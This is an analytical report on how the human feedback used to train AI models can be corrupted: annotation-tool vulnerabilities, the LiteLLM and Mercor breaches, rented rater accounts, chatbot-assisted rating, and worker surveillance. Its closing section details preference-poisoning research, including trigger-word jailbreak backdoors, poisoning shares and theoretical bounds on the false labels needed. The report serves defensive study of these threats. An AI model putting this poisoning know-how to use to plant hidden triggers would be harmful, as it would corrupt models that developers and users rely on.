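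INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64485* (2025) describes a flaw in CVAT that let an ordinary user overwrite files in storage shared with other systems. The flaw has a medium severity score, but it may matter more for feedback than the score suggests. If the overwritten files included images waiting for annotation, display fidelity would have failed because raters would have judged substitutes. Each label would still match what its rater saw, so comparing submitted and stored labels would not reveal the problem.

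For the main flaws in the two tools, OSV, INCIBE, GitLab, CraftedSignal and CERT.hr list these details:

| Flaw | Access needed | Possible effect | Severity | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label Studio, CVE-2025-25296 | No account, but a victim had to open a link | Theft of data, takeover of a session | 6.1 | 1.16.0 |
| Label Studio, CVE-2025-47783 | No account, but a victim had to take some action | The same, and actions in the victim's name | 6.1 | 1.18.0 |
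| Label Studio, CVE-2026-22033 | An account | Takeover of other accounts | 5.4, 8.1 or 8.6 | None listed by May 2026 |
| Label Studio, CVE-2026-76073 | An account | Reading, changing or deleting other organisations' annotations | 8.7 or 8.8 | None listed by late August 2026 |
| CVAT, CVE-2025-64485 | An ordinary account | Overwriting shared files | 5.3 | 2.49.0 |
| CVAT, CVE-2026-23516 | Permission to create a label, and a victim who views or edits it | Temporary use of the victim's access | 5.4 | 2.55.0 |
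| CVAT, CVE-2026-23526 | A staff account | Full access to all data | 8.8 | 2.55.0 |
| CVAT, CVE-2026-44369 | Permission to edit a guide | Requests with the reader's privileges | 8.5 | 2.64.0 |

An attacker needs an account or some role in a project to exploit most of these flaws. On a company's internal tool, that would limit the danger, since the company knows its staff. But a data vendor gives accounts to large numbers of people it recruited online, so its security depends partly on verifying raters' identities.

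Developers also run software that records conversations between people and models. Langfuse, an open-source example, stores traces (records of what an application did at each step), prompts and evaluations. If a developer takes prompts or user ratings from these logs, the logs are part of the feedback channel.

The published Langfuse flaws mostly concern secrets and personal details. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-41487* (2026) describes how, until version 3.167.0, an ordinary project member could obtain the key that Langfuse stored for a model provider. AKAOMA's *langfuse CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* lists CVE-2025-64504, which exposed names and email addresses in other organisations, but no traces, prompts or evaluations. Only OSV's *CVE-2025-59305* (2025) clearly concerns data integrity. It let any logged-in user start certain database maintenance jobs, possibly corrupting data. This is much less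 precise than choosing a record and changing its verdict, although a damaged log could still end up in a training set.

LiteLLM is a library that developers use to connect applications to many AI services. LiteLLM (2026) reported on 18 March that some customers' safety filters could cause the library to write credentials into logs and traces in plain text, where anyone with access to the logging system could read them. The break-in at Mercor started with the same library less than a week later.

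### The break-in at Mercor

The attack began further upstream, with Trivy, a security scanner that the hacking group TeamPCP had compromised. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy on new code. According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by the heads of the company behind LiteLLM, the build system fetched Trivy without specifying a known version and kept the credentials for publishing new releases where every step of the build, including the scan, could read them. The attackers took those credentials and, on 24 March 2026, published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software.

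The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. They collected passwords and keys, including credentials for cloud services and databases, from any machine that installed them. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) dates the release to 27 March, but LiteLLM's own timeline gives 24 March, which fits what Mercor later told its raters.

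Mercor told affected raters in June, in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), that the malware had let an unauthorised person access some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and that this person had downloaded data. How the intruder got from a stolen credential into those systems is less certain. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, an update for security professionals, mentions reports that the intruder used a credential for Mercor's private network.

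According to Hartman, Mercor confirmed the incident on 31 March and was the first organisation to acknowledge publicly that the campaign had hit it. Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. The extortion group Lapsus$ had claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents.

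Lapsus$ published samples to back up its claim. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) cites TechCrunch's report that the samples included what looked like internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the group or immediately respond to Smalley, who wrote *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. Mercor has since confirmed that someone downloaded data, but it has not said publicly how much. The four-terabyte figure therefore remains a claim by Lapsus$, which had an interest in making the theft look large. The Next Web first presents the figure as Mercor's finding, then attributes the breakdown to court filings and the hackers.

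Among Mercor's customers, Meta paused its work with the company indefinitely, The Next Web wrote in early April, citing Wired. OpenAI said it was investigating but did not pause its projects, and Anthropic made no public comment on its exposure. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* treated only three facts as firmly established at that stage, namely that the attack had reached Mercor through LiteLLM, that Mercor had contained it, and that at least one major client had paused work.

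According to The Next Web, the AI companies worried most that their data selection criteria, labelling protocols and training strategies might have been exposed. Such a leak would breach confidentiality, but it could also weaken integrity, because an attacker who knows the checks can more easily get false labels past them.

Contractors had filed at least seven class actions over the breach by 22 April, according to Bindley (2026) in *USA*. The plaintiffs allege that it exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor disputes the lawsuits. If the allegation about screenshots is accurate, it suggests that material a vendor gathers to supervise its raters can itself become a target for theft.

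On 25 June Mercor announced that it had completed its investigation, with help from Google's security firm Mandiant and others. Mercor (2026) wrote that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that it had no evidence that the data had been used for fraud. The company also said that no employee data was involved and that the effect on customers' information was "very limited", because many customers "operate on their own platforms rather than ours".

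Mercor added that all frontier labs, the companies building the most advanced models, had increased their work with it in recent months. This seems to conflict with teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, which reports that Meta has ended its work with Mercor after a security review. Perhaps Mercor did not count Meta among those labs. Either way, we can learn little about the state of customers' data from whether they stayed.

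The wider damage from the LiteLLM attack is still uncertain. *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (SC Media, 2026) reports an estimate by the security company CloudSEK that the attack exposed more than 2,500 organizations and 430,000 automated build pipelines. CloudSEK describes these figures as reconstructions of who was exposed and says they need independent verification. They also don't show whether anyone used the stolen keys.

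LiteLLM was compromised again on 21 October 2026. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces this to a file that the company accidentally published in May, which contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff removed the file but did not revoke the key, and an attacker later used it to gain control of LiteLLM's code repositories. A malicious version of LiteLLM was on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads.

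After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff planned to sign releases so that users could check where they came from. In October, according to LiteLLM, its release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The signature was genuine because the attacker had reached the system that made signatures. The same could happen to signed and hashed labels if an intruder controlled the software that signs them.

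### Editable project documents at Scale AI

In June 2025, just after Meta invested $14 billion in Scale AI, Business Insider reviewed dozens of the company's Google Docs that were open to anyone with the link. They included private emails and confidential training materials for Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, adds that some of the files were editable.

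Editing is the more worrying part for feedback, because project documents can contain the instructions that raters follow. Suppose a stranger edited one to tell raters to prefer short answers to medical questions, even when these left out warnings. Conscientious raters would comply. Even if they saw both responses displayed accurately, and their labels reached the training run unchanged and under the right names, the labels would be wrong for the developer's purpose. Changing an instruction can affect every comparison made after it, whereas changing a stored label affects only one.

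There is no public evidence that an outsider changed any of Scale's instructions. Ticong does not specify which files outsiders could edit, so those files may not have included instructions. If someone did edit the instructions, Google Docs' version history would let staff find the change afterwards, though not necessarily who made it. A manager or an experienced rater might also notice that a familiar rule had changed.

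### From a break-in to a changed label

An intruder who can copy a database may not be able to change the labels in it, because copying requires only read access and changing a label requires write access. A credential may allow both, but many organisations give reporting tools and analysts read-only access. The LiteLLM malware looked for database credentials, among other things, so it could have collected some that allowed writing. Mercor has not disclosed which credentials the intruder used or what they permitted.

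An intruder who breaks into a vendor's database can reach the labels only if they are stored there. If a customer runs its own annotation platform, as many of Mercor's do, raters' judgments may never enter the vendor's database. The intruder would then need separate access to the customer's system, such as a rater's login. This arrangement probably protected some of the feedback in March 2026. But Mercor wrote only of "many" customers, and did not publish how much labelling took place on its own systems.

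Once a vendor has delivered a batch, the developer has its own copy, so later changes to the vendor's database would reach training only if the developer fetched the records again. The intruder had access to Mercor's systems for at most seven days. If Mercor delivered weekly, as in the typical contract Lambert describes, those seven days would cover about one batch per project, plus any older work still waiting for review.

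Finally, the altered labels have to pass the developer's checks and be numerous or concentrated enough to affect the model. Passing the checks may be easier, since swapping a modest share of labels hardly lowered test accuracy in Wu's experiments.

Nobody has published evidence that an intruder completed this chain at Mercor. The company describes access and downloads but mentions no changes to data. That omission isn't strong evidence that the labels are intact. The letter to raters was about their personal information, so Mercor had no reason to discuss preference data in it. The public update likewise covers which experts, customers and employees had information affected. Mercor mentions no comparison of stored labels with earlier copies in either document. It did share separate findings with each customer, so the AI companies may know more than the public.

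The behaviour of the people who claimed the theft is a better reason to doubt that they changed labels. Lapsus$ announced what it had, published samples and put the data up for auction. Secretly altering labels would work only if nobody examined them, and a public extortion attempt makes customers examine everything, as Meta and OpenAI both began to do within days. This fits Banerjee and Aarne's view that criminals have more profitable things to do than corrupt a model.

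It applies only to people who want publicity, though. Nolan writes that it was not clear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data, and that researchers believed TeamPCP was working with several groups. Credentials that pass between groups could also reach someone who avoids publicity. There is no evidence that this happened at Mercor, but one group's publicity doesn't rule out access by others.

The evidence on annotation tools has a similar gap. The advisories establish that certain versions would have let people take over accounts or, with CVE-2026-76073, rewrite other organisations' labels, but they do not report anyone doing so to a real training set. Thefts of personal data tend to become public because thieves advertise the data and the law requires companies to notify the people affected. A company that found altered labels might have no duty to disclose them, and would have commercial reasons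 not to.

Mercor could settle part of the question by publishing whether the intruder's credentials gave write access and whether anyone compared its stored labels with backups from before 24 March. Those backups would not include labels that raters submitted during the week of the break-in. Checking those labels would require a record made elsewhere when they were submitted, such as a copy on the customer's own platform.

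## Raters' identities, computers and input devices

Saving a copy of a label at submission doesn't show who submitted the label. The account name on it identifies the rater only if the platform tied the account to the right person and that person did the work, rather than someone renting the account, a relative or a chatbot.

### How a platform ties an account to a person

Outlier is Scale AI's platform for people who write prompts and rank chatbot answers. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, describes how workers join such platforms. They enter a name, address and phone number, confirm the number, provide identity and tax documents, and set up a way to receive payment. Most of this is automated because the companies want to recruit quickly.

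Under Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company and suppliers such as Persona, an identity-verification firm, may collect selfies, video and pictures of an identity document, and derive facial measurements from them. They do this at sign-up and "at regular intervals thereafter". Scale AI also records technical details such as the internet address and device identifiers, and it may share personal information with a customer to show that it has confirmed a rater's identity.

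A face check can show that the person at the camera resembles the photo on the document and controls the account at that moment, but not who does the tasks between checks. An owner who rents out an account may still be available to take the selfies. Between checks, the platform has to rely on indirect signs, such as a login from an unexpected country or a sudden change in how someone works.

Raters' accounts can also depend on other companies. Scale AI lets people log in with a Google or Facebook account, so anyone who takes over that account may get into the rater's account as well. Some raters receive their accounts from a business partner of Scale AI, and the partner's administrator may be able to access and control the information in those accounts.

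Developers often pay for expertise too, and confirming a rater's name doesn't confirm their degree. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* relays an investigation by *Inc.* magazine into Bulba Experts, a Scale AI programme that worked on Google's models in 2023 and 2024. A former manager at Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, told *Inc.* that clients required certain degrees but that nobody verified them. Scale AI replied that the story was full of inaccuracies. Its 2025 policy mentions using recordings to check skills as well as faces, but not how often it does so.

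### Rented, shared and sold accounts

People trade accounts mainly because of pay. Outlier and its competitors base pay on what is customary in each country, so an American or European account can earn far more than a Kenyan or Indian one for similar work. Some workers in poorer countries buy an account outright, while others work on someone else's account and split the money with the owner.

AlgorithmWatch's reporters tried both selling and buying accounts in this market. Posing as a resident of Spain, they met a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an Outlier account under a Spanish identity and said he obtained ten accounts a day this way. The reporters stopped when Outlier's system asked for a photo ID, so they never learned whether the check would have caught him. When they tried to buy an account, they paid $100 in two instalments, received no account, and were asked for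 another $50.

They then posed as a Romanian account owner who would let someone else do the work for 40% of the earnings. Six people in Kenya responded. One showed them a Canadian account he said he had worked on the week before, keeping half the pay. Another sent dates and project names from an Italian account. A third said he ran a team and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for reasons he couldn't work out.

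The screenshots and project details are fairly good evidence that some people do work under other people's names. The figures of ten accounts a day and 40 blocked accounts come from people advertising their services, and AlgorithmWatch could not confirm them. If 40 accounts were blocked, that also counts in Outlier's favour, since the company found them. An American student who works for Outlier in Germany told the reporters that the company had begun banning far more people.

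Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups illicitly selling access to real and fake AI training accounts, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Facebook's owner, Meta, removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged them. It is hard to estimate the number of working accounts from the number of groups, especially when some sellers have no accounts to sell.

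AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. Outlier didn't answer directly. It said every contributor must pass identity verification before getting work, and that it uses several layers of safeguards, including "real-time behavioral signals". Identity verification before work starts doesn't address the question, because a rented account has already passed it.

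The harm an impostor does depends on what the developer wanted from the labels. The man with the Italian account specialised in mathematics, and someone in Nairobi can check a proof as well as someone in Italy. If the developer wanted to know which of two jokes Italians find funnier, his label would be nearly useless. The man with the Canadian account said that platforms mostly suspend accounts for poor work. If he is right, quality checks may not remove impostors who do good work, and the customer would receive good labels attributed to the wrong people.

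A more general problem arises when one person or team controls many accounts. Checks that measure agreement between raters assume that each rater decides independently. Suppose a project has 400 accounts, one team runs 40 of them, and software picks five accounts at random for each item. On about 8% of items, at least two of the five judgments would come from that team. This can inflate the agreement score even if the team means no harm, because its members may share notes or habits.

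Families sometimes share an account too, according to AlgorithmWatch, with each member completing tasks when they have time. The record would then attribute several people's judgments to one rater. An analyst who saw that rater's standards shift from morning to evening might think the rater was tired.

### Chatbots doing the rater's work

A rater can also hand the work to a language model. According to internal documents that Landymore describes, contributors to Bulba Experts sent in gibberish, wrong information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Supervisors were advised to screen entries with ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect ChatGPT text. Scale AI said it had clear safeguards to remove such material before anything reached customers. The documents do not show how much of this material ended up in Google's training data.

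*The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes private WhatsApp groups in which labelers advise each other on finding good work and on using existing AI models to do that work.

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) is the best-known attempt to measure how many crowd workers use language models to do their tasks. They asked 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They recorded keystrokes, which showed when a worker pasted text, and trained a classifier to tell human summaries from ones written by ChatGPT. From both sources, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The sample was small. Other kinds of work might also have produced a lower figure, because chatbots can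 summarise text easily.

In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues again set a summarising task and estimated that about 30% of workers used a model when the instructions didn't mention it. Asking workers not to use models and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this share by about half. But when the researchers asked workers not to use models, the summaries contained fewer of the keywords that carried essential information.

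In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero asked participants from a popular platform for recruiting research subjects whether they had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions, and 34% said they had. Self-reports avoid a classifier's errors but miss people who don't admit to using a model. The 34% also includes anyone who had ever used one this way, so it could be much higher than the share of answers that a model wrote.

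These estimates are close to one another, even though the researchers used very different methods. But all three concern writing by crowd workers or survey participants, and models are much better now, so the estimates don't establish how many of the people who rate responses for AI developers use chatbots in 2026. The share could be higher because the tools are better and more familiar, or lower because platforms such as Outlier now watch for chatbot use.

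Chatbot use is also harder to detect in ratings than in writing. A preference judgment may be a single click, which leaves no text for a classifier to examine and no pasted passage in the keystroke log. The platform can check how quickly the rater answered or whether they switched windows, but honest raters sometimes work fast and look things up too. Comparing the rater's verdict with a chatbot's doesn't help much either, because a careful person and a chatbot will both choose response A if it is plainly better.

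Known-answer tasks can't be relied on here either, because an AI agent may pass checks that catch careless people. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent, built for the study, that filled in surveys and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which are questions designed to catch people who aren't reading. This shows what such software can do but doesn't measure how many people run it.

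Heavy chatbot use could make a dataset look better by the usual measures. Veselovsky's team, in their follow-up, and Zhang and colleagues both found that text from models was more uniform than text from people. If the same holds for verdicts, raters who consult the same chatbot will agree more often, and an organiser who uses agreement as a sign of quality will judge their work to be better.

A platform also can't punish everyone it suspects without punishing some honest raters. Suppose 30% of raters use a chatbot, and a detector flags 90% of them but also 10% of the honest raters. Out of every 100 raters, it flags 27 who used a chatbot and 7 who didn't, so about one in five flagged raters is honest. A detector with those error rates could help a platform decide whose work to re-examine, but it would be a poor basis for withholding pay.

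The way platforms pay can also encourage the behaviour they forbid. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) relays a Reuters interview with Thomas Le Bonniec, a researcher who spent two years studying Outlier. Citing workers he had interviewed, Le Bonniec said the platform offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. That leaves about seven minutes per task without sleep, and under five with eight hours of sleep. Depending on the task, that may be a strong reason to bring in a chatbot or another person.

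### From the hand to the software

Even when the right person uses the right computer and judges independently, the annotation page may receive a different click from the one they made. The click passes from a mouse or touchpad through the operating system and the browser to the page, and something could change it at any of these points.

Security engineers use the term *trusted path* for a protected connection between a person's input device and the software that acts on it. The standard description is control SC-11 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), better known as SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of safeguards for US federal agencies. SC-11 calls for a physically or logically isolated path between the user and the trusted parts of a system. Only the user or the system's own security functions can open the path, and other programs can neither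 read nor change what the user enters through it. For example, some Windows computers require users to press Ctrl, Alt and Delete before logging in. Ordinary programs can't intercept that combination, so a fake login window can't take the place of the real one.

At a minimum, SC-11 covers logging in and confirming one's identity again later. That isn't enough for feedback, because a protected login secures the password but not the hundreds of verdicts that follow. A trusted path for ratings would also have to carry the verdicts, and it would need a trustworthy display to be of much use. Both would be hard to provide through a web page on a freelancer's own laptop. NIST leaves SC-11 out of its baseline, the set of controls that an agency starts from, even for agencies' most sensitive systems.

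A compromised keyboard could record passwords and add or change typed text, including the example answers that experts write. A compromised mouse could add or move clicks, so that the page registers B when the rater chose A. The server would receive an ordinary submission from the right account and the right computer. The label would have integrity but not authenticity, because the rater never made that choice.

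A compromised mouse receives no information about what is on the screen, so it can't target the response that contains the warning about bleeding. Unless it worked with software that could read the page, its false clicks would add little more than random noise. The page would also normally highlight the wrong choice before the rater pressed "submit". Some raters would notice, although Wu's experiment with swapped choices suggests that many would not.

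A remote-control session doesn't have these limits, because the person controlling the computer can see its screen and can type and click as if sitting in front of it. They can read both responses and choose the wrong one on purpose, or do the work for money, like the people AlgorithmWatch met. The platform would detect the usual device in the usual place, because the computer is still there.

Workers in other remote jobs have hidden their identities and locations. In July 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that a court had sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. She had kept company laptops at her home so that North Korean IT workers could operate them from abroad and appear to be in the United States. The workers had used stolen identities to get jobs at more than 300 US companies. Their employers had made the same assumption a data vendor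 makes when it treats a known laptop at a known address as a sign of who is using it.

Ordinary input hardware can also be vulnerable. In 2016 the security company Bastille disclosed a group of flaws, which it named MouseJack, in wireless mice and keyboards from seven manufacturers. An attacker within radio range, up to about 100 metres, could send keystrokes to the computer as if from the owner's device. A software update could fix the flaw in some products, but owners had to replace the others.

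Neither of these cases concerned AI feedback, and there is very little public information about input hardware in feedback work. Bastille tested consumer and office equipment, not an annotation system. The published accounts of the break-ins at Mercor and LiteLLM describe stolen credentials and malicious code, with no role for a keyboard or mouse. Developers and vendors rarely disclose what equipment their raters use, so it is hard to tell how exposed they are.

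Hardware may not be the most likely route for an attacker, because tampering with one person's mouse would affect only that person's labels, and the attacker would have to reach that person first. Someone who wants to submit judgments under another name can buy access to an account more cheaply, even allowing for swindlers. One seller offered AlgorithmWatch's reporters access to an Indian Outlier account for $25. These reasons are weaker for a small group of employees whose judgments carry unusual weight, since an attacker might find one of their computers worth the trouble.

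### What it costs to watch raters more closely

Companies can try to counter rented accounts and pasted verdicts by checking raters' faces more often and recording more of what happens on their computers. Scale AI does both, and on 27 October 2026 a privacy organisation asked regulators in four countries to decide whether its monitoring was excessive.

The Vienna-based group noyb announced five complaints under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. Each concerns an individual worker. Two went to the Austrian authority and one each to the authorities in France, Italy and the Netherlands, according to Rijo (2026) in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*. A company with a main office in the EU would normally deal with a single lead regulator. Scale AI has no such office,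 so the complaints went to four authorities, which could in principle reach different conclusions.

The first grievance is about trackers, software that reports what a visitor does on a website. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Reuters report, the complaints refer to as many as 19 trackers and to recordings of keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, Le Bonniec's research group, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replay of a whole work session. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that, in the Dutch case, a recording of one worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026 showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and Fullstory, among others. According to the same article, the French complaint alleges that Fullstory logged cursor activity and keyboard input.

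The complaints also describe Persona's checks as invasive and repeated without explanation. They allege that four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and never got an answer.

Scale AI rejected the allegations on 28 October as "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and that they require consent. It said it uses its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential projects and pay people correctly. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the company denies selling contributors' personal data or using it to train customers' models. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing when Popular AI published the article on 3 November. noyb wants them to investigate and consider fines, but its announcement gave no date for a decision.

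Only some of this tracking has an obvious security use. Keystroke logs are the kind of evidence that Veselovsky and colleagues used to detect pasted text, and replaying a session could help settle whether a rater really read both responses. Sending details of a rater's work to an advertising network is much less obviously useful for identifying an impostor. Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" Scale AI says in its policy that it shares personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing.

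Such sharing also happens outside Outlier. Researchers at Northeastern University tested nine products that employers use to monitor staff, and all nine passed identifying details, such as names and email addresses, to third parties. Third-party code may also pose a security risk, because if it runs inside an annotation page, the labels depend partly on the security of the companies that supply it. noyb's complaints are about privacy and don't allege that any tracker altered feedback.

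Scale AI has a separate tool that records raters' screens on certain projects. Popular AI describes the company's notice of 19 August 2026 about the tool, which takes an image about once a minute and sometimes records video, which can capture other browser tabs, notifications and private messages. Scale AI states that the tool doesn't record the webcam, the microphone, or keystrokes beyond what appears on the screen. Automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image, so the rate of false accusations matters.

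Workers start the tool themselves and may refuse, but those who refuse can't do paid work on the projects that require it. Scale AI's public reply emphasised consent, but for screen monitoring the notice relies on "legitimate interests", a different legal ground that requires a company to weigh its needs against the rights of the people affected. There is enough fraud on the platform to give Scale AI a serious argument, and the company could cite AlgorithmWatch's findings. A regulator would still ask whether a less intrusive method would work nearly as well.

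The recordings provide limited evidence about labels. A screen image might show a chatbot open in the next tab, but not one on the rater's phone. It could also show the text the rater saw, which very few other records do. But the company deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and can keep video for 90 days. If batches are delivered weekly, images from the first days of a batch may be gone by the time the developer begins to examine it. Keeping everything for longer would help investigators, but would also expose more data in a theft.

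## False ratings by insiders and coordinated users

Face checks and screen recordings do little to stop raters who use their own accounts and deliberately pick the worse response, perhaps because they were bribed. If they do this to change what a model learns, it is called preference poisoning. The term covers anyone who deliberately adds or alters preference data for that purpose.

Since 2023, researchers have poisoned small models, in some cases with a few hundred false labels. But theoretical work from 2025 suggests that an attacker may need more poisoned data as the honest dataset grows. Much of the apparent conflict comes from different assumptions about what the attacker can control.

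### Three levels of access

A rater who receives a prompt and two finished responses controls only the label. They can mark the worse response as better, but someone else wrote the prompt and a model wrote both responses. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) describes this as arguably the most realistic case.

Someone who can add whole pairs has much more freedom, because they supply the prompt and both responses as well as the label. A vendor's engineer with write access to the export file could do this, as could anyone who publishes a preference dataset that developers download.

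Ordinary chatbot users write prompts and vote on the responses. They can't write the responses themselves, and their votes are mixed with those of many other people. But they can cast false votes without getting a job, passing a screening test or breaking into a system.

Real arrangements can fall between these levels. The raters for Anthropic's early assistant wrote their own prompts, so a dishonest rater could have chosen the prompt and the label, but not the responses.

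### The first experiments

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated such a rater trying to plant a backdoor. The finished model was meant to comply with harmful requests whenever a prompt contained a secret word and behave safely otherwise. The researchers altered part of Anthropic's public harmlessness dataset, which has about 42,500 comparisons, and trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on it.

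The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, cut its accuracy at recognising the harmless response from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. Poisoning 4% cut it to about 30%. Guessing would score 50%, so with the secret word present the reward model rated the harmful response higher more often than not. On prompts without the secret word it stayed as accurate as before, even with 10% of the data poisoned, so a developer who ran the usual tests would have seen nothing wrong.

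Corrupting the finished model required poisoning about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 conversations. In the reinforcement learning step, the reward model scores the responses, so the attacker no longer labels anything. The 5% figure assumes that the developer reuses the poisoned prompts in that step. A smaller share was enough when training made more passes over the data, or when the backdoor covered a single harmful topic.

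Rando and Tramèr mention the simple precaution of having one person write the prompt and another compare the responses. A dishonest rater acting alone could then no longer both choose a prompt and falsely label the responses to it.

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied a rater who could only change rankings. Reversing some rankings trained a model to write longer answers, which cost more to generate, without making it less safe. Another version of the model gave long answers only when a question contained a trigger word. A safety test would not detect either change, and a developer might well mistake the extra length for an ordinary shift in style.

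*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) then tested two types of attack on 22 models in eight scenarios. The effect had a log-linear relationship with the share of poisoned data, meaning that plotting one of the two on a logarithmic scale gives a straight line. The poisoning also carried over to triggers that were not in the training data. Larger models were not always more resistant, and the influence of size varied between model families. Rando and Tramèr likewise saw no clear benefit from size, although they compared only two sizes. These results give no particular reason to expect that size alone protects a model, but all the models tested are small compared with the leading ones of 2026, so the results don't measure the risk to the largest models.

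A model can learn a false preference without fully acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapted the *PoisonBench* set-up and trained two models with DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs. In each run, 10% of the pairs taught the model to express a negative view of AI when a certain kind of topic came up. On new prompts, both models did so more often than before, but less often than their learned preferences would suggest. Their scores on a standard test of helpfulness and harmlessness still improved, so that test did not reveal the poisoning.

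### How much false data would an attacker need?

Experiments can show that a certain amount of poisoned feedback worked in a particular case, but they can't establish the minimum needed. Several groups have tried to derive that minimum mathematically, using simplified models in which each response has a fixed list of numerical features and training only adjusts the weight of each feature.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, consider an attacker who adds whole pairs. The attacker knows everything about the training set-up and can make up responses with whatever features are needed. The goal is a model that behaves almost exactly like a target model of the attacker's choice. For RLHF on single exchanges, the smallest number of added pairs that achieves this, n, satisfies

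n ≤ (λw² + 2Nw) / 0.278

apart from rounding. Here N is the number of honest pairs, w is the overall size of the reward model's weights that would produce the target model, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. If N is 100,000, w is 1 and λ is small, the formula gives about 720,000 false pairs, seven for every honest one.

That looks reassuring, and Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite the work as showing that an attacker needs numerous added pairs, in proportion to the original dataset. But the formula is an upper bound. It establishes that 720,000 pairs would be enough, and leaves open whether 7,000 would be. The paper also has a lower bound, for DPO:

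n ≥ (λ / 0.278)(d − t)² − N

Here d is the distance between the weights of the target model and those of the starting model, and t is the error the attacker will tolerate. This bound subtracts the number of honest pairs, so with a large honest dataset it falls below zero and no longer rules anything out, as Nika and colleagues acknowledge. Their result therefore supports the claim that misleading a model may take a very large poisoned set, especially if the target is far from the starting model, but it doesn't prove that it must. They also conclude that DPO becomes harder to mislead relative to RLHF as d grows.

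Yang and colleagues analyse an attacker who can only reverse existing labels, and for DPO they derive a minimum that doesn't vanish:

number of reversals ≥ G / (2β)

G measures how strongly training on the honest labels would push a model away from the attacker's target, and β is the setting in DPO that scales how far the model has moved from its starting version. Reversing one label can change the push by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least G/(2β) reversals. If G is 40 and β is 0.1, that is 200 reversals. G adds up the push from all the honest pairs, so it generally grows as a developer collects more judgments that contradict the attacker's aim. There may also be no combination of reversals among the existing pairs that leads to the target.

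Kusaka and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds on the minimum number of labels an attacker must reverse, and show that a smaller set of false labels can often have the same effect as a larger one. The reduction is greatest when the reward model uses few features compared with the number of pairs. A skilled attacker may therefore need a smaller share of poisoned data than published experiments have used.

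However, this attacker can see the entire labelled dataset. A hired rater normally sees only their own tasks, so the calculation applies better to a vendor's engineer. Kusaka and colleagues also let the attacker adjust the probability of each label continuously, although real labels are binary. They acknowledge that practice may differ from the theory.

### Why small and large numbers can both be right

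The rater in Rando and Tramèr's experiment needed few false labels partly because no honest rater used the secret word, so nothing in the data contradicted those labels. Nika and colleagues' attacker wants to control the model's behaviour on every prompt, including those for which honest people have already rated responses. The honest data counteracts such an attack at every point, and the estimated number of false labels needed rises with the size of the dataset.

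An attacker who can only change labels cannot write the prompts or responses, so some goals may be impossible. A broad, simple goal, such as making the model give longer answers, may still be feasible because one response is longer than the other in nearly every pair.

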